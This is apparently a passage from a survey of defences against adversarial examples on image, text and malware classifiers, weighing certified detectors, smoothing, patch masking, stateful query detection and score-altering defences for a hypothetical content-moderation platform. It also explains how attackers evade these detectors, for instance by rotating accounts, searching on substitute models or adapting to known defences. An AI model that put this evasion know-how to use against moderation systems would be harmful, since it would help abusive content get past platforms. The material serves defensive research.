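Zhang and colleagues say that their detectors formally certify many of the rejections on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, for example, the centroid detector certified the rejection of 75.0% of all successful attacks. A rejection is certified when L′ is at least L*, a value that depends on the attacked picture and its clean original.

For the search detector, when the attacker uses the whole budget, the condition simplifies to

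−q(z′) ≥ q(x)

The defender's search must therefore find a point where the attacker's label trails by at least the margin that the clean picture had. The clean picture is available in a laboratory test, but a defender in deployment has never seen it, and for a harmless upload it does not exist. As a result, a deployed defender cannot know which of its rejections are certified.

The condition is also weaker than an ordinary certificate, which does not depend on the attack used. It guarantees only that the detector rejects one particular attacked picture, which the test has already observed. A different attack on the same original leads to a different L′, for which the condition may fail. When Zhang and colleagues used an attack designed with the detector in mind, the certified share on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 fell from 75.0% to 8.5%. A more thorough search raised it to 77.5%.

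In principle, a detector could guarantee to catch every successful attack. The clean original always lies within ε of the attacked picture and has a different label, so a complete search of that range would always find a label change. A complete verifier could replace the ten-step search, but it would be far too slow for live traffic. Practical detectors are faster because their search is incomplete, and an attacker who knows this can look for pictures on which the search misses the label change.

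Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack only partly tests this. It uses 100 steps to search for the wrong answer with the largest possible margin, which makes the label harder to change back. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, it fooled the classifier on 98.5% of pictures, but none of them got past either detector. On ImageNet, at the budgets tested, at most 2.8% of attempts fooled the classifier and evaded the search detector. For the centroid detector, the figure was at most 0.9%. The search detector caught 99.5% of standard attacks at ε = 0.1 but only 87.4% of these adaptive ones.

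These results are much better than those of most detectors in the previous section, although on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 both detectors also reject more than 90% of harmless pictures. But the attack does not simulate the defender's search. A stronger attack would look for a wrong label that survives the search's ten steps, for instance by making the gradients it follows misleading. Its success would not contradict the theorem, which covers all attacks only when the detector uses a valid bound on L.

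Speed is a clearer advantage. On an older data-centre GPU, checking an ImageNet picture took 0.19 seconds with the search detector and 0.42 seconds with the centroid detector, compared with 3.8 seconds for a randomized-smoothing detector. At 0.42 seconds per picture, about five such GPUs could check the platform's million daily uploads. A car would need a faster detector, since Zhang and colleagues put the time limit for its vision system at tens of milliseconds.

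### Retraining makes the detector usable

The second row of the table shows that retraining the classifier also lowers the detector's FPR, which matters for the claim that a defender who cannot retrain is left with detection. Adversarial training of the CIFAR-10 network cut the centroid detector's FPR at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, and training on noisy pictures, a milder treatment, cut it to 51.5%. The detector was the same in each case, but retraining left fewer harmless pictures near a change of label, so the detector had fewer to reject.

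This detector therefore works worst with a fixed classifier, where it would reject more than 90% of harmless pictures at the customary CIFAR-10 budget. It works tolerably with a retrained classifier, but retraining also hardens the classifier, which may then need no detector. On average, the hardened models on RobustBench correctly label 76.36% of pictures under attack at the same budget, without rejecting any. Zhang and colleagues' retrained network with its detector labels at most 67.8% of harmless pictures and rejects the rest. Most of that difference may come from the networks, since theirs is VGG16, an old design.

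The detector is still useful on a hardened classifier. An average RobustBench model gives a wrong answer on the other 24% of pictures under attack, whereas the detector rejected more than 99% of the successful attacks on the retrained network. A rejection may well be better than a wrong answer at a face-recognition gate where people can show a pass card instead, but it may not be on a platform with few reviewers.

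### Smoothing as a detector

Randomized smoothing can also serve as a detector, by rejecting any input whose certified radius is below ε. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test at ε = 0.1, this detector did worse than chance, rejecting 53.0% of attacks and 60.2% of harmless pictures.

The test setup explains much of this. The certificate covers the vote, but the attacks targeted the ordinary classifier's answer. When an attack fools that classifier but not the vote, the detector finds a large radius and accepts the picture, and the system returns the wrong label. The test also fed noisy copies to a classifier that had not been trained to handle noise, with no denoiser in front. It used 512 copies with σ = 0.25, which cannot certify a radius above about 0.55 at 99.9% confidence, so the FPR on ImageNet reached 100% at ε = 0.6.

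Smoothing becomes a certified detector if the defender puts a denoiser in front of the classifier and returns the label that wins the vote. If an attack within ε changes the winning label, the attacked picture cannot have a valid certificate of radius ε, so the detector rejects it, except for a small probability of sampling error.

Carlini and colleagues' system, which used a diffusion denoiser, certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, so a detector built on it would reject at most 28.9% of harmless pictures at that radius. The centroid detector rejected 15.4% with ViT-B/16, but it needs gradients and has no usable guarantee on an ordinary network. The smoothing detector needs only labels, so a customer with black-box access could run it. However, it takes up to 10,000 queries per picture, so the platform could run it on only a few uploads.

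### Taboos and secret keys

In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018) trained a network so that certain patterns of internal activity do not occur on expected inputs. Adversarial examples often trigger one of these "taboo" patterns, which sets off an alarm. The trainer can choose different taboos for different copies of a network, so the choice works like a secret key. An attacker who learns to avoid the taboos in one copy may still trigger those in another.

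*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) describes a later version that adds a certificate. According to its abstract, the method guarantees detection of adversarial inputs for certain ℓ∞ sizes, under a reasonable assumption. Zhang and colleagues instead describe the guarantee as ensuring that harmless inputs will not be flagged, while some attacks may go undetected.

Their measurements do not fully match either description. On CIFAR-10, the stricter of two settings rejected 3.0% of harmless pictures and caught 49.9% of PGD attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.02. The centroid detector caught all of them but rejected 6.0% of harmless pictures. These tests used ℓ2 attacks on a scheme certified for ℓ∞, so they do not show that the certificate is wrong. A defender with a fixed classifier cannot use the scheme, because the taboos have to be trained into the network.

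Another recent detector uses a secret key but leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) round each pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, according to secret bits. They then compare how a picture relates to its neighbours in the rounded version and in the classifier's internal signals. They prove that, under assumptions about how pictures are distributed, attacks will with high probability disturb the two arrangements differently. A separately trained model makes the final decision. "Provable" here refers to likely differences and error rates, which is weaker than a proof that no attack within the budget can get through.

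### Covering patches

Stickers and other patches need a different budget, one that lets the attacker replace everything inside one small square, anywhere in the picture, but nothing outside it. Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification does not cover such attacks, and certified detection works against them with very little access to the classifier.

The defender prepares a set of masks, each blanking out part of the picture, so that any possible patch position lies wholly under at least one mask. The classifier labels the full picture and each masked copy, and the detector raises an alarm if any labels differ.

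Suppose a clean violent picture gets the label "violent" under every mask, and an uploader adds a patch that changes the full picture's label to "harmless". One of the masks hides the whole patch. Under that mask, the patched picture is identical to the clean one, so the classifier must label it "violent". This label differs from the full picture's label, so the detector raises an alarm, whatever the patch contains.

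This proof doesn't require the classifier's weights or scores, and it works for any classifier that gives the same answer to the same input. The platform could run the check on its vendor's service. With nine masks, the check would take ten queries per picture, a small fraction of what smoothing needs.

The guarantee covers only attacks on clean pictures that keep their correct label under every mask. In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested such methods against patches that take up 2% of an ImageNet picture, and the best one's guarantee covered 73.98% of pictures. As with the Lipschitz detectors, the defender cannot tell whether the guarantee covers an upload's unseen original. But an attacker can run the masks on many pictures and start from one that the guarantee doesn't cover.

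A masked-copy detector may also raise an alarm when the system could have recovered the right answer. CrossCert addresses this with two systems that each try to recover the correct label despite a patch, one by using masks and the other by taking a vote among small pieces of the picture. If their labels differ, or if the masking system cannot determine a label, CrossCert raises an alarm. For some pictures, it can guarantee that every patched version keeps the correct label and raises no alarm, which prevents an attacker from forcing a rejection. With 2% patches on ImageNet, this stronger guarantee covered 39.52% of pictures, and the ordinary detection guarantee covered 63.15%. Both recovery systems used networks that the researchers fine-tuned, so a customer would need its own models to get the same results.

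Extending the guarantee to more pictures brings more false alarms. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which also raises an alarm when the classifier is unsure about any masked copy. This lets HiCert cover clean pictures that get a wrong label under some masks, as long as the classifier has low confidence in those labels. HiCert needs the classifier's confidence scores as well as its labels.

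On ImageNet with 2% patches, the simple mask check covered 69.3% of pictures and raised false alarms on 16.0% of those the classifier labelled correctly. HiCert, with its confidence threshold at 0.8, covered 82.0%, almost every picture the classifier got right, but its false-alarm rate was 48.6%. At these rates, the platform would have to review about 160,000 harmless uploads a day with the simple check and nearly half a million with HiCert. At a threshold of 1, HiCert would raise an alarm on every picture. In one test with real patch attacks, the simple check withstood every attack on 67.2% of pictures and HiCert on 94%.

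## Obstructing attackers who search by sending queries

An attacker who cannot read a classifier's weights can search for an adversarial example by trial and error. The attacker changes a picture slightly, sends it, checks the classifier's answer, keeps the change if it helped, and tries another. Each attempt adds a near-copy of the picture to the query log. A defender can detect the search by comparing these queries, even though a detector that examines inputs one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

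The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the classifier returns. Numerical scores show the attacker whether each change helped. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks using scores can halve a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy within 100 queries per picture at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the classifier returns only a label, most small changes to the picture don't change it, so the attacker has to send many similar pictures to find where the label changes.

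In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight query attacks on several classifiers. On ImageNet, the four label-only attacks that nearly always succeeded averaged between 8,783 and 12,402 queries. Across the eight attacks, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures.

In the running example, uploaders learn only whether the platform publishes their picture, so they would need a label-only attack. If each of the day's 100 adversarial images came from its own search of 8,783 uploads, the searches would make up 88% of the platform's daily traffic. Most of the 100 images must therefore have been made some other way.

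Comparing queries cannot reveal an attack that consists of a single query. One likely source of such attacks is a substitute model, on which an attacker can search unobserved before uploading only the finished picture. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest defending against these attacks by training the classifier on adversarial examples made with other models, but a defender with a fixed classifier cannot do that. Antivirus software that runs on customers' own computers has a similar weakness, because an attacker can buy a copy and search in private.

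### Near-copies from one account

Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones. The 2019 scheme by Chen, Carlini and Wagner does this separately for each account:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each picture into 256 numbers. Its training gives similar numbers to a picture and to shifted, rotated or brightened copies of it.
2. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances.
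3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history.

The threshold is the value at which 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures would raise an alarm if somebody sent them all in random order. Using fewer neighbours would allow earlier detection, but the threshold would have to be stricter to keep false alarms at 0.1%. The encoder makes it harder to disguise a near-copy by shifting it slightly, and it lets the service avoid storing users' pictures. At four bytes per number, a million queries take about 1 GB.

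The scheme detected both of the label-only attacks in the first test. One took an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, and the other took 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a rule that needs 50 neighbours. Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the test let the attacker continue from a new account after each alarm. Attackers who disguised their queries still set off at least 100 alarms on average.

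The protection therefore depends on the price of an account. If a new account costs ten cents, 288 of them cost about $29. If each needs a separate phone number or credit card, the attack is much harder to carry out. False alarms are also a problem, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would cancel about 1,000 honest users' accounts a day on the platform.

### Fingerprints that work across accounts

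Li and colleagues followed one attacker who changed accounts after every alarm. The account-based scheme rejected 6 of 328 queries, and the 322 it answered were enough for the attack to succeed. Pooling all users' queries into one history would solve this but make the scheme too slow. With a million stored queries, checking each new one took 12 seconds, so the platform would need about 140 machines to keep up with its uploads.

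Blacklight makes the comparison fast enough to cover all accounts. It uses a one-way hash, a function that turns data into a short code. Identical data always gives the same code, different data almost always gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code. Blacklight processes each picture in four steps:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the colour values and rounds them to steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, which removes most small changes.
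2. It lays the values out in a row and hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for larger pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
3. It sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps 50 from one end of the list as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It rejects the picture if more than 25 of those hashes also appear in the fingerprint of any single earlier picture.

Because the hashes are effectively random, the 50 that Blacklight keeps are a fair sample of the whole picture. If two pictures have 90% of their runs in common, their fingerprints will share about 45 hashes. With a threshold of 25, Blacklight therefore rejects pictures that share roughly half their runs or more with an earlier one.

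A fingerprint takes up at most 1.6 KB, and a database of a million queries takes up about 2 GB. The time to check a picture barely grows with the size of the database. Checking an ImageNet picture takes 20 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so a single processor could check the platform's daily uploads in under six hours.

Blacklight detected all eight attacks tested on all four image sets. It usually needed between 2 and 8 queries, although one attack got up to 42 answers before being detected. In seven of the attacks, it rejected more than 96% of the queries. A rejected query gets no answer, whichever account sent it, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight also stopped three attacks on a film-review classifier, each after two queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

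Unlike these attackers, the platform's uploaders don't have to keep their changes small. When Li and colleagues allowed changes four times as large on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected 40% of each of two kinds of attack. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 raised the detection rate to 95% for one kind but left the other at 40%. It also raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

### Honest users who send similar pictures

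Honest users also send near-copies, such as several shots of the same scene. Blacklight's false positive rate was 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs. On Flickr photographs, tested in sets of 80,000 that shared a keyword, the rate also averaged 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". On frames from videos of celebrities it was 1.74%. Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before these tests. The platform could handle exact duplicates by repeating its earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information, but a reposted picture that an app has compressed again would not be an exact duplicate.

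At a false-positive rate of 0.37%, the platform would wrongly flag about 3,700 uploads a day. The low base rate of attacks is less of a problem here than for detectors that judge single inputs, because one search produces thousands of suspicious queries. If an attacker sent 8,783 near-copies in a day and Blacklight flagged them at its 97.6% detection rate for that attack, about 70% of the day's flagged uploads would come from the search. Reviewers could also look at a group of near-copies at once. On a day without a search, however, all the flags would be false alarms.

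*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's scores to tell an attacker's search from a series of harmless near-copies. In a search, the attacker chooses each picture using the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. Scores for harmless near-copies, such as stills from a security camera, should go up and down without a pattern.

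Their detector has two phases. The first groups similar pictures using hashed samples, much as Blacklight does, but with coarser rounding and more randomness. Once a group has 15 pictures, the second phase lists the score each one received for the first picture's label. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, then checks whether later scores depend on earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm if scores without such dependence would show a pattern at least this strong less than 2.5% of the time.

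In the main ImageNet test, this detector caught nearly all of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless pictures. Blacklight at its recommended settings caught 91% of the attack queries but wrongly flagged 42% of harmless pictures. A version tuned for accuracy raised no false alarms but caught only 54% of the attack queries. Camera stills made up 29% of the harmless pictures, which explains much of Blacklight's high false alarm rate. But even if Blacklight flagged every still, it must also have flagged nearly a fifth of the ordinary pictures. That is about 50 times the rate that Li and colleagues measured, so the two teams may have been running Blacklight differently.

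A rate of 6% would still mean 60,000 false alarms a day on the platform, though it probably receives fewer camera stills. The main test also shuffled the stills, which would hide any natural drift in their scores. A second test kept them in order, and the detector raised no alarm on 100 sequences of 50 stills. It might be more prone to false alarms on stills from a camera that films a street as daylight fades.

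The new detector needs little memory, about 25 megabytes in these tests, but it reacts more slowly than Blacklight. It took up to 20 queries on average to identify a search on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. An attacker who receives full scores might finish some searches before the detector identifies them.

### Searches against malware classifiers

Schemes designed for image classifiers transfer poorly to malware classifiers. A malware classifier typically receives a list of features that a program has or lacks, such as the system functions it calls. An attacker adds or replaces whole features, rather than slightly changing thousands of colour values as in an image, and usually needs 100 queries or fewer. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested three earlier stateful schemes on DREBIN, a collection of Android programs, and found that on average 62% to 71% of attacks still evaded detection.

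MalProtect, which defends malware classifiers, gives each query several scores. One measures how close the query is to an earlier one. Another counts the features the two share, because an attacker who modifies malware must keep the features that do the damage. A third measures whether the program has unusually many features. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs, and measures how badly it reconstructs the query. A small model combines the scores. If it detects an attack, the service answers "malware", which looks to the attacker like another failed attempt.

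Against attackers who knew the training data, MalProtect cut the average evasion rate from 91% to 6% on DREBIN, from 94% to 5% on a set of Windows programs and from 84% to 13% on newer Android programs. It detected attacks after about two queries on DREBIN and six on the other sets. Rashid and Such report that false positives stayed close to the level of the classifier alone.

The reported storage figure, 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries, looks too low. It allows only 8 bytes per query, while DREBIN's 58,975 yes-or-no features take about 7,400 bytes uncompressed. Even at that size, the whole history would take only 74 megabytes, so delay is the greater problem. Checking a query against 10,000 earlier ones took at most 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and that time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. Several of the scores also depend on statistics from the training data, which a customer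 would have to replace with statistics from its own files.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Blacklight's and MalProtect's designers both tested their schemes against attackers who knew how they worked. None defeated Blacklight when its secret random pattern was switched on, and the evasion rate against MalProtect did not rise significantly. Other researchers' tests have been less favourable. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes earlier stateful schemes as often vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It proposes a stateful defence of its own, which links each query to its most similar predecessor and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting graph.

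Lee and colleagues report results for two versions of one such attack. Against Blacklight, the two versions succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet pictures within 50,000 queries, but neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. Neither got past the first phase of Lee and colleagues' new detector on either dataset, but the researchers tried only 20 pictures from each. With no successes in 20 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

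A defender can respond by flagging pictures that are less alike, but this causes more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) derives a limit on this trade-off. In its model, lowering the false alarm rate also lowers the highest detection rate that a stateful defence can reach, and that maximum is lower still when the attacker's queries are more spread out. But spreading queries out also makes the answers less useful to the attacker, so a defence that attackers can evade may still make their searches longer.

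### Misleading the search with altered scores

A service that returns scores can also alter them to mislead an attacker while keeping the label. Most score-based attacks follow the margin, keeping a change if the margin shrinks and discarding it if the margin grows. The defence by Chen, Huang and colleagues, known as AAA, divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction within each. If q is the true margin and ⌊q/τ⌋ is q/τ rounded down, AAA aims to report

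2τ⌊q/τ⌋ + τ − q

With τ = 6, the defense reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 2 as 4. An attacker who has cut the true margin from 5 to 2 therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the change. The reported margin never falls below zero, so the label stays the same.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AAA kept a classifier's accuracy at 80.59% against 2,500 queries per picture from Square Attack, a strong score-based attack. The best earlier defence in the comparison, adversarial training, kept 67.44%. But AAA only obstructs the search and removes no adversarial examples, so an adversarial picture prepared on a substitute model works as well as before.

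The reversal is also predictable, so an attacker who notices it can allow for it. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin follows a wave and reverses only part of the time. Fu and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly, with 2,500 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per colour value, about 13/255. On the RegNet-Y network, accuracy with AAA-sine was 61.7% against the standard attack and 41.5% once the attacker adapted. With the first version, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 17.5%.

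### The Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed the Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers whichever way they read the scores. It also divides margins into intervals of length τ. If b is the bottom of the interval that contains q, the defence reports one of two values:

upper: b + hτ + (1 − h)(q − b)

lower: b + hτ − h(q − b)

The constant h lies between 0 and 1. The defence cuts each interval into 50 narrow stripes and uses the two formulas in alternate stripes. The table shows what happens with the tested settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, as an attacker steadily reduces the margin.

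| True margin | Formula | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Lower | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | Upper | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | Upper | 4.53 |

When the true margin shrinks, the reported margin shrinks under the upper formula and grows under the lower formula. The attacker cannot tell which formula produced a given answer, so neither a rise nor a fall in the reported margin reliably indicates progress.

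A theorem covers a version of the defence that picks the upper formula at random with probability p. It applies when the starting margin is at least τ and no step of the attack can move the true margin by more than s. Under these conditions, an attacker who always follows the reported margin downwards succeeds with probability at most p raised to the power ⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, even with unlimited queries. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, this limit is about 3% if s is 1 but 50% if s is 3. The limit does not cover attackers who change tactics.

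The evidence for those is only experimental. Fu and colleagues tried four variants of Square Attack against each defence, and the table shows the lowest accuracy that any variant produced.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| AAA, first version | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA-sine | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Random noise on every input | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
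| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

The attack variant that worked best against the Dashed Line Defense is generally weak, since it left even the undefended RegNet-Y at 61.5%. The defence apparently works by forcing attackers to use less efficient methods. Someone may still find a better attack against it, as happened with AAA within a few years.

### What altered scores cost honest users

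Neither defence changes the label, so only users who rely on the scores are affected, but they can lose a lot. Suppose a two-category classifier converts margins to confidence in the standard way. A picture with a true margin of 5.0 would normally get a confidence of 99.3%, but the Dashed Line Defense reports a margin of 0.30, which corresponds to 57%. With the same defence, a nearly identical picture with a true margin of 4.9 gets 99.5%.

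If the platform blocks pictures that score above 80 for violence, it would block one of these and publish the other. The same distortion would disrupt detectors that measure changes in confidence, as RTD-Guard does for text, and would invalidate a margin certificate. A smaller τ distorts the scores less but gives weaker protection.

To limit this damage, AAA also steers the reported confidence towards a calibrated value. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Chen, Huang and colleagues report that calibration improved in every case they tested. However, calibration is measured as an average, so individual scores can still mislead. If AAA reports a margin of 1 for a picture whose true margin is 5, the reported confidence cannot exceed 73%.

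A service could instead stop returning scores. Honest users would lose the scores entirely, but attackers would need thousands of queries rather than dozens. The extra queries would also give a stateful detector more evidence of an attack.

### Adding noise only to doubtful inputs

Random changes to the input also disrupt a search, because the attacker can no longer tell whether an answer changed due to the latest adjustment or due to chance. But they make the classifier less accurate for everybody. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, reduce this loss of accuracy by altering a picture only when the classifier's confidence in its original answer is below a threshold. The service then adds noise to the picture, crops it or compresses it, and returns the classifier's answer for the altered version.

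This works because label-only attacks have to explore the boundary between two labels, where the classifier's confidence is low. In one example, the attacker blends a picture of a cat with one of a bird. The classifier's confidence in "cat" starts at 97.7%, and at the point where the label changes, its confidence is about 44% for each animal. Confidence is much higher for most pictures from honest users, so the service does not interfere with those queries.

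The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with one level of noise, against a label-only attack designed for randomized classifiers. The attacker had 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 3, six times the usual budget. Without the defence, the classifier labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly.

| When the service adds noise | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 82% | 71% |
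| Confidence below 97% | 87% | 64% |
| Confidence below 80% | 94% | 59% |
| Confidence below 50% | 95% | 44% |

At the 80% threshold, the defence keeps most of the protection and loses one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. On the platform, that loss would mean 10,000 more mistakes a day, compared with 130,000 if the defence added noise to every upload. The figures under attack are rough, because Zimmer and colleagues measured each on only 100 pictures, so each could be off by about ten points.

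Retraining still protects better against this attack. Among defences that kept about 91% accuracy on ordinary pictures, an adversarially trained model withstood it on 83% of pictures, and selective cropping on 43% at best. Against another label-only attack, selective compression held up on 84% of pictures and the retrained model on 76%.

The platform could use this method with its vendor's classifier, because the method needs only the confidence score and permission to send a second query. If a tenth of uploads fell below the confidence threshold, the bill would rise by about a tenth. The method would not work with a service that alters its scores, because a reported confidence of 57% might then belong to a picture that the classifier had classified with high confidence. It also doesn't defend against an adversarial picture that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, which an attacker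 could make using a substitute model. Unlike purification, it doesn't alter such a picture.

### Who receives the queries

Li and colleagues assume that the defender hosts the classifier and receives every query. The platform does neither, but it can still fingerprint its users' uploads before forwarding them, because Blacklight needs only the pictures. This would reveal a search by an uploader, even one who used hundreds of accounts.

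Checking the platform's uploads for near-copies would not reveal a search that took place elsewhere. An attacker could become a customer of the same vendor, use that account to run the search with access to the model's full scores, and upload only the finished picture to the platform. The vendor would receive all the near-copies and could reject them, but the platform would receive a single upload. If the vendor's model runs inside each buyer's own account, as on AWS's marketplace, the vendor doesn't receive the queries either.

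A host may also have promised not to keep its customers' inputs, as Microsoft has for its moderation model. Storing Blacklight's fingerprints is easier to square with such a promise than storing the images themselves, because nobody can feasibly turn the fingerprints back into images, but whether it complies depends on the contract's wording.

Altering scores makes sense only if attackers can see them. The platform's uploaders never see their scores, so the platform would gain nothing by altering them. Its vendor might have good reason to alter scores if attackers are among its customers, and the platform would then have to set its thresholds using the vendor's deliberately distorted scores.

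## Designing a defence around a model that stays fixed

Even a customer who receives only labels can use several defences. In the table, each level of access also allows the defences listed for the levels above it. Every row assumes that the defender receives inputs before the classifier does.

| Access to the classifier | Defence | Attacks it addresses | Proved or measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Denoiser and majority vote | Small ℓ2 changes, whoever prepared them | Proved, apart from a small sampling error |
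| Labels only | Comparing the labels of masked copies | One patch of limited size | Proved for pictures that keep their correct label under every mask |
| Labels only | Purification without a vote | Small changes | Measured |
| Labels only | Comparing each query with earlier ones | Searches by trial and error | Measured |
| Scores | Hiding suspicious words and comparing confidence | Word substitutions | Measured |
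| Scores | Noise on doubtful inputs | Label-only searches | Measured |
| Scores | Altered scores, if attackers receive them | Searches guided by scores | Measured, apart from a theorem about one simple attacker |
| Readable weights | Verification of chosen inputs | Every change within the budget | Proved |
| Readable weights | A detector that runs its own small attack on each input | Small changes | Measured on ordinary networks |
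| Changeable weights and suitable data | Adversarial training | Changes like those in training | Measured |
| Changeable weights and suitable data | Training for certification | Small changes | Proved, with a large loss of accuracy |

Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as three kinds of mitigation that have held up against strong attacks. The platform in the running example can use only smoothing. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of mitigations "ad hoc and fallible", because for many tasks nobody has a learning algorithm with proven security, and they note that new defences often look powerful until somebody tries an unforeseen attack. They still see value in testing, which can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. They also advise comparing defences on several measures at once, since a gain in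 robustness may reduce accuracy.

### Three designs for the platform

The first column of the next table describes a smoothed wrapper that takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies of every upload. The detector uses only the image, has an assumed true positive rate of 95% and false positive rate of 1%, and sends the images it rejects to human reviewers. The monitoring design fingerprints every upload with Blacklight and flags near-copies of earlier uploads.

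| | Smoothed wrapper | Detector with human review | Query monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the vendor per day | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |
| Added delay per upload | About 47 seconds on one GPU, less if several share the work | Short for most uploads, possibly hours for those under review | About 0.02 seconds |
| Effect on harmless uploads per day | About 58,000 more wrong or missing answers | 9,999 go to reviewers | About 3,700 flagged |
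| Attacks it addresses | Small changes from any source | Attacks like those in the detector's tests | Searches that use the platform's own upload page |
| Guarantee | Proved, up to an ℓ2 radius of at most 0.62 | None | None |

The smoothed wrapper is the only design with a guarantee, but at a tenth of a cent per query it would cost $1 million a day. The delay could be much longer than the estimated 47 seconds, which assumes the faster interpretation of the published speed. The guarantee doesn't cover the cropping and blurring that real attackers use.

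The detector's true positive rate of 95% is plausible only against people who copy known attacks. The verifier, the best detector in the adaptive tests described earlier, caught 21.5% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%. If the platform's detector performed the same, reviewers would still spend about 84 hours a day on rejected images but would see only 21 or 22 of the 100 adversarial ones.

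Monitoring takes few resources, but reviewing 3,700 flags a day one at a time would take about 31 hours of work. It would probably catch few of the 100 images, since most of them cannot have come from searches on the platform. Fenaux and colleagues consider rate limits the main defence against query-based attacks. With a limit of 100 uploads per account per day, a search of 5,000 queries would take one account 50 days, or 50 accounts one day. Rate limits do not affect an attack prepared on a substitute model, because it needs only one upload.

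Combining the three defences seems more sensible than relying on any one of them. The platform could fingerprint every upload, take a vote over 100 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 uploads it trusts least, and send the doubtful cases from both checks to reviewers. This would about double its current bill. An attacker with an old account and a cropped picture would still get through.

### Why layers do not simply add up

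Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the detectors' misses are independent, 10% × 10%, or 1%, of attacks get past both. If both detectors miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second detector adds only false alarms. With an FPR of 1% each, the pair would reject between 9,999 and 19,998 harmless images a day on the platform.

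He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured how much such misses overlap. They built CIFAR-10 attacks against each of three detectors and tried them on the other two. Of the attacks that got past a detector trained on the images themselves, 96% also got past one that uses the classifier's last hidden layer. At that rate, the pair in the example would miss 9.6% of attacks instead of 1%.

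The overlap in the other direction was only 21%, but an attacker who knows about both detectors does not need overlap. The attacker can treat the highest suspicion score as the score of a single detector and run an ordinary attack against that. When He and colleagues did this with all three detectors, the average change to a picture rose from 0.11 to 0.18 in ℓ2 distance, still well below the usual limit of 0.5.

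They also attacked feature squeezing, whose designers had chosen its parts to complement each other. It classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the three answers differ too much. Reducing colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the whole scheme succeeded on every picture with an average change of 0.601. Attacks on colour reduction alone had needed 0.945, which is odd because a picture that fools the whole scheme will usually fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The attack on colour reduction was probably less efficient.

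All these attackers had access to the classifier's gradients, which the platform's uploaders lack. The results are also nearly a decade old, and the defences were weak. *ATHENA* (2020) answers that two or three weak defences are too few, but that many diverse ones can complement each other. Each of its weak defences is a separate classifier trained on images transformed in one particular way, and the system combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. A defender with a fixed model and no training data cannot build such an ensemble. Covering many known kinds of attack is also easier than resisting one attacker who targets the whole ensemble.

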